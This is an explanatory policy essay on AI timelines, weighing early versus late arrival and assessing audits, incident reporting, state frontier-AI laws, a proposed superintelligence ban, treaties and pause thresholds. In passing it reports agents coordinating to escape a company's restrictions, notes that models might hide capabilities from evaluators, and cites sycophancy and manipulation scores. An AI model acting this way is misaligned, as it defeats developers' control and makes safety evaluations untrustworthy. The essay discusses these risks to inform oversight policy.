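Many people in AI safety think they should plan mainly for early arrival even if it is unlikely. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that people may be preparing too little for AI to come soon. If it comes late, there will be more time and probably more people to work on the problem, but if it comes soon, only those already working on it can help. Each extra project also tends to achieve less than the last, so work done while a field is small should do more good. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* similarly concludes that funders should probably be spending more now.

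A commenter on Ord's essay who gives a 50% chance of AI fully automating its own research within five years adds three reasons. It is easier to plan for a world that still looks like today's. Early arrival is more dangerous, so safety work can remove more risk. Projects designed for short timelines usually remain useful if AI arrives later, while slow projects are worth little if it arrives early. This last reason is important if true, as the 55% threshold in the example shows.

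*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research group Forethought, gives the most detailed reply. It compares cases in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It agrees that early arrival is more neglected and more dangerous, but points out that people would have had less time to prepare. The community of donors and researchers it studies has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If that growth continued, the community would have two to six times as many resources in 2035 as in 2027.

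Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is better. Two of the note's authors separately estimated how good the future would be without a takeover. Both found it about 30% to 50% better if automation came in 2035 than in 2027, mostly because a sudden early change would make it easier for a few people to seize power. Their estimates were lower for 2045 than for 2035 because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. Cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore be worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. For someone who also thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the 2027 figure doubles to between 2.6 and 3 points.

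The authors warn that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day, so their numbers are a poor guide to exactly where the threshold lies. But the numbers do show that claiming early arrival is neglected isn't enough to justify giving it all the attention.

Forethought gives different people different advice. Experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably concentrate on early arrival, since skilled people would then be the main shortage. Donors should give more weight to arrival in 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. People trying to improve the world after advanced AI arrives, for example by preventing coups that use AI, should tentatively plan for still later dates, because humanity is more likely to avoid an AI takeover if AI arrives later.

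Ord makes a similar point with his own work. He used to think it was too late to write another book about catastrophic risks, because a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he gave only a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book would keep 80% of its expected value. Even someone who put that chance at 50% should write the book if, without transformative AI, it would do more than twice as much good as their next best option. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have much effect, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

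Acting as if time is short also makes plans depend on forecasts that change quickly. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's published forecast earlier in 2026 gave a 28% chance of AI at the level of top experts by January 2029. By late November he was above 50%. In the two-project example, the slow project is more than three times as good as the quick one at 28%, but the two are about equal at 64%. Wiblin (2026) recalls that timelines became much shorter in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and then lengthened again before the end of the year. A student who left a doctorate when timelines shortened would have regretted it when they lengthened, and may no longer regret it now that they have shortened again.

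### The costs of a false alarm

If advanced AI arrives later than people warned, or turns out to be easy to control, those who gave the warning will lose credibility. Ord expects some of this loss in 2027, because many people treated the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. He observes that when a forecast names a year, most people think they can complain once that year arrives and nothing has happened. If those who worry about AI look foolish in 2030, officials may ignore them in 2035, when the warning might be right.

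Christiano is taking the same risk. Even his full-speed figure leaves about a 50% chance that no takeover will have happened by late 2029, and many people would then say he was wrong. That is a reason to state the probability with every warning and to say in advance what would count as evidence against it, but not a reason to stay silent about a danger that large. Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. A campaigner in the discussion *enough about ai timelines we already know what we need to* would rather leave dates out of public arguments, arguing that they cause panic and lead people to quibble about the forecast instead of facing the evidence.

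Governments that rush to prepare for transformative AI can also pass rules that backfire if it arrives later than expected. Ord's example is the US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. If transformative AI arrives by 2028, the restrictions may have preserved an American lead. If it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and may be ahead. Ord reports that the White House considered this danger when it drafted the rules but concentrated on shorter timelines.

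Burnout harms the people doing the work, and it can also reduce how much they get done. A researcher might be able to work at one and a half times the normal pace for two years before having to leave the field, or work steadily for ten. The sprint produces three years' worth of work, while the steady pace produces two if AI arrives in two years and ten if it takes at least a decade. If those were the only possibilities, the sprint would produce more on average only if the chance of arrival in two years were above about 88%. A few weeks of intense effort before a deadline is different, because the researcher can rest afterwards.

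Safety work may also draw money and attention away from current harms. Gray Swan tests for these as well, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17% for sycophancy, or flattering and agreeing with users, and about 31% for dark patterns, or ways of manipulating users. Some work helps with both present and future dangers. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers, for example, reduced sycophancy and deception, among other problems. Other harms, such as biased hiring software or the surveillance of warehouse workers, have less to do with whether people can control a superintelligence. A donor who moves money away from work on those gives up a fairly certain benefit today for an uncertain one later, and the people who would have benefited lose out whether or not the alarm is false.

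## Which preparations make sense whether change is fast or slow?

A measure is worth taking on almost any timeline if it has small downsides and would still be useful if advanced AI came late. Outside audits of AI companies and better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics meet both conditions. A pause in AI development, a ban on superintelligence or a treaty would have much larger downsides, so the case for them depends on how likely rapid and dangerous change is. People with different timelines might still agree now to pause if AI crosses a set threshold, but only if someone can measure in time whether it has.

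### Cheap measures that help either way

| Measure | If change is fast | If change is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Published data on how much AI speeds up AI research | Gives an early sign of an explosion | Shows what is holding progress back |
| Incident reports | Reveal a loss of control while it is still small | Reveal which products fail, and how |
| Outside audits | Check promises about dangerous models | Check ordinary safety claims |
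| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff warn about unreleased models | Lets staff report negligence |
| Defences in computing and biology | Limit what a hostile AI could do | Limit hackers and natural epidemics |

The data on AI research may be the hardest to get, because companies fear that sharing it would help their competitors. Anthropic gave that reason for redacting most of the key evidence from METR's assessment. A company could instead give the data to a regulator in confidence, but outsiders would then have to trust the regulator's interpretation.

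Incident reports are useful partly because so little is known about how people misuse AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it misses whatever journalists don't hear about. Companies can miss incidents too. In July 2026, the public learned that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents had got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to notice, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). A reporting deadline doesn't help if nobody has found the incident, so companies also need good monitoring and employees who feel safe speaking up.

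Many defences work whether or not an attacker uses AI. Someone who gets help from a chatbot to design a virus still needs materials and equipment to make it, and governments can restrict access to those. Narayanan and Kapoor think automated searches for software flaws help defenders more than attackers, but that advantage depends on how quickly developers fix the flaws and users install the fixes.

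### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor call their policy resilience, a term they take from the scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who define it as a system's capacity to deal with harm. It means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody predicted. Governments can also analyse a new technology's risks in advance, restrict it as a precaution, or make companies pay for damage afterwards. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can identify most of AI's risks before people use it, and it is often hard to prove in court what caused a harm.

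They divide the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building knowledge and skill, through research funding, transparency rules and more technical experts in government
- direct protection, through early warning systems, incident reporting, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and help for defenders who adopt AI
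- spreading AI widely, through competition, several regulators instead of one, and open models that anyone can download

They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because these would help whatever happens to AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience is meant for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

People can agree on these policies while disagreeing about the future. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI deeply wrong but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right. It argues that if AI will make attackers much stronger, slowing down defenders would be especially dangerous.

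The fourth group of measures is different because open models would make a superintelligence harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this, yet they recommend pursuing these measures cautiously for now and being ready to change course. Changing course would not undo earlier releases, however, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

They also reject the usual method of multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but an AI catastrophe has no comparable past cases. They prefer policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. This approach works well for the first three groups. It can't justify releasing open models, which would do harm if superintelligence came soon, so anyone who recommends releasing them is implicitly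 judging that superintelligence probably won't come soon.

### Problems that later AI can't solve

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) start from nearly the opposite forecast. They think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, could begin within a decade, and would bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. To show how this would shorten the time for decisions, they imagine the past century running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

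Some people who expect an intelligence explosion think only alignment needs work now, because an aligned superintelligence could solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching harder by hand today has limited value. But they give several reasons why other problems can't wait.

Some problems will arrive before an AI that could solve them. A small group might use weaker AI to seize control of a country, and the superintelligence that came later would then belong to that group. Some solutions also take years, even with excellent advice. Countries need time to negotiate treaties, and the politicians and chief executives in office when an intelligence explosion begins may stay there until it is over. Early rules also tend to persist. The last major international agreement on outer space has stood almost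 unchanged for nearly 60 years, and governments may negotiate its successor by about 2027.

People will also accept some deals only while they don't know who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to share power and respect the other's sovereignty if it reaches superintelligence first. Suppose a country can have either a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources or a 20% chance of all of them. The expected share is the same, but the first resources matter more than the last. If the value of a share is the square root of its size, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.20. Once one country has clearly won, it no longer has this reason to share. The winner could break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such promises credible would be very hard.

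MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend many of the same things as Narayanan and Kapoor. MacAskill and Moorhouse say little would be lost if much of the preparation proved unnecessary, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by "no regret". Both pairs want governments to understand AI better. One obstacle, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, is that British and American officials who do sensitive work can't easily use the best models available to the public. Both pairs also want to prevent a few people from controlling AI, and they favour institutions that can cope with unforeseen events.

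MacAskill and Moorhouse differ from Narayanan and Kapoor on how widely AI should be available. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many people to have access to superintelligent advice, but not to knowledge such as how to design a bioweapon. That knowledge would be hard to withhold from people who can modify an open model. They also suggest that the US and its allies could build a lead over other countries and use it to slow down at the most dangerous point. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restricting AI to a few powerful organisations creates single points of failure, just as the dominance of Microsoft Windows once let a single worm infect computers around the world.

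### What three state laws assume

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that all three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and place heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This includes incidents in which a model escapes its developer's control.

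| Law | Status in December 2026 | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | First of the three; protects whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | New state oversight office; no whistleblower rules |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 | Yearly outside audits; anonymous reporting by staff |

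California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, as Alston & Bird note, and New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. The New York law lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois followed in July with the first state law to require outside safety audits. Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

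None of these laws depends on a particular timeline. They let companies keep building AI, but require them to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report what goes wrong. Someone who expects slow change can support them, because an AI could help kill 50 people without being superintelligent.

Their timetable and strength suit slow change better, though. On Kokotajlo's forecast, AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research before the first Illinois audit. On Erdil's median date of 2040, auditors would have about twelve years to learn to do the job well. The audits also check whether companies follow their own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so a company with weak standards could pass. In New York and Illinois, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's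 revenue for the smallest company with the heavier duties. None of the main duties requires a company to report how much AI speeds up its own research, the figure that would best show whether faster change is coming.

Congress might replace or suspend these laws. A bipartisan House draft would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Three years is a modest delay if advanced AI is decades away, but on Kokotajlo's forecast those could be the years that matter most. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal from Senate negotiators that would also override state laws, but would place a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. That proposal does more to prepare for fast change, but it relies on officials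 being able to recognise a dangerous model before its release. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the Democrats' gains in November's elections could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

### A pause, a ban and a treaty

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines all three expensive measures. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, ban superintelligence permanently, and commit the US to seeking agreements that ban it everywhere. Violators could face 20 years in prison. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare this penalty to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

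Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. The sponsors could reintroduce it, but President Trump, who opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, could veto it. Casar now also wants a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he hopes some Republicans would support.

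Supporters of a pause argue that companies are making AI more capable faster than they are learning to control it. A pause would give safety researchers time to catch up and companies time to secure their work against theft. It would also delay useful products and medical research. The proposed pause has no end date, because it would last until a department that doesn't yet exist had finished its rules.

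Even people who expect an intelligence explosion have reasons to hesitate about pausing work on algorithms. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that improving algorithms faster now might make the explosion gentler, because fewer easy improvements would be left when AI took over the research. By the same reasoning, if a pause stopped software work while factories kept making chips, progress could be more sudden once the pause ended. This conflicts with Christiano's request for a halt to work on training algorithms. Whether to pause depends partly on whether the safety work done in that time would outweigh the faster progress afterwards.

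A permanent ban requires the stronger belief that no company will learn to control a superintelligence, or that nobody should be allowed to try. Some people in the industry hold a version of this belief. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, backed the bill and said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

The bill would ban much more than superintelligence. Its definitions cover any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. The bill also prohibits systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive people or to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account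 the bill would outlaw existing products. Casar has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). There is good reason to include some precursors, because a ban might be too late to enforce once superintelligence exists. But a trait that leading models already have can't distinguish future dangers from present ones.

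Narayanan and Kapoor object more generally that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable people can reject. Almost everyone agrees that private nuclear weapons would be dangerous, but informed people still disagree about superintelligence. Stronger evidence of danger would weaken the objection.

A treaty would address the main complaint about a national pause, that other countries would carry on. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have both said they would support slowing down if others did, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. If most developers feel that way, each may keep racing only because it expects the others to. Pinsent Masons reports that British lawmakers are seeking a ban on superintelligent AI. Sanders has often pointed out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty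 with Mikhail Gorbachev.

AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. Inspectors could look for the enormous data centres that train leading models, but MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 1/243 as many in five years, so inspectors would have to watch far more buildings. The fixed limit in the state laws has the same weakness. A treaty that worked for only five years could still be valuable to someone who expects superintelligence in 2028, because it would give safety researchers more time, but someone who expects it in 2050 might reasonably save the diplomatic effort for later.

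### Agreeing on a threshold in advance

A promise to pause only if AI crosses a measured threshold causes no loss until that happens. Suppose a pause causes a loss of 10, in whatever units people choose. An immediate pause causes that loss even if the danger is far away. If the threshold marks the arrival of AI better than any expert, a promise covering the years before 2029 has an expected loss of 5 for someone who gives arrival by then a 50% chance, 2 for someone at Erdil's 20%, and 0.2 for a sceptic at 2%. The sceptic can therefore sign without changing their forecast, and everyone bears the full loss only if the fast forecast comes true.

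MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a trigger point for the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half of machine-learning researchers' work. Otherwise each advance may look too small to act on. It isn't clear how close Anthropic's figure of 26% by August is to that trigger, because that depends on whether a task AI does under high-level supervision counts as automated. The parties would have to agree on such definitions before any of them had a stake in the answer.

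Companies have already made promises of this kind. Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if they couldn't make their technology safe enough, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that none of the three has done anything meaningful to back up its promise. The office is campaigning for a ban, so it isn't neutral, but voluntary promises are flawed because the company that would lose money by pausing also chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

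Even an independent evaluator might notice too late that a model has passed the threshold. METR published its estimate about twelve weeks after starting work at Anthropic. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 1.7 in twelve weeks. A model might also hide what it can do, or a new one might jump past the threshold between tests.

Companies and governments then need time to respond. Suppose AI with a time horizon of 1,000 hours would be dangerous, and a company needs twelve weeks to measure the horizon and another six months to secure its work. Horizons would grow more than fivefold before the company was ready, so the threshold would have to be about 180 hours. At METR's estimated rate of growth, AI would reach that around July 2027.

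A threshold that low is harder for sceptics to accept, because AI may cross it and then turn out to be harmless or stop improving. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is an extreme case, with precursors set so low that today's models meet them. Faster measurement would allow a higher threshold. If companies routinely reported the relevant figures and an evaluator needed only two weeks, the threshold could rise to about 290 hours with the same margin of safety.
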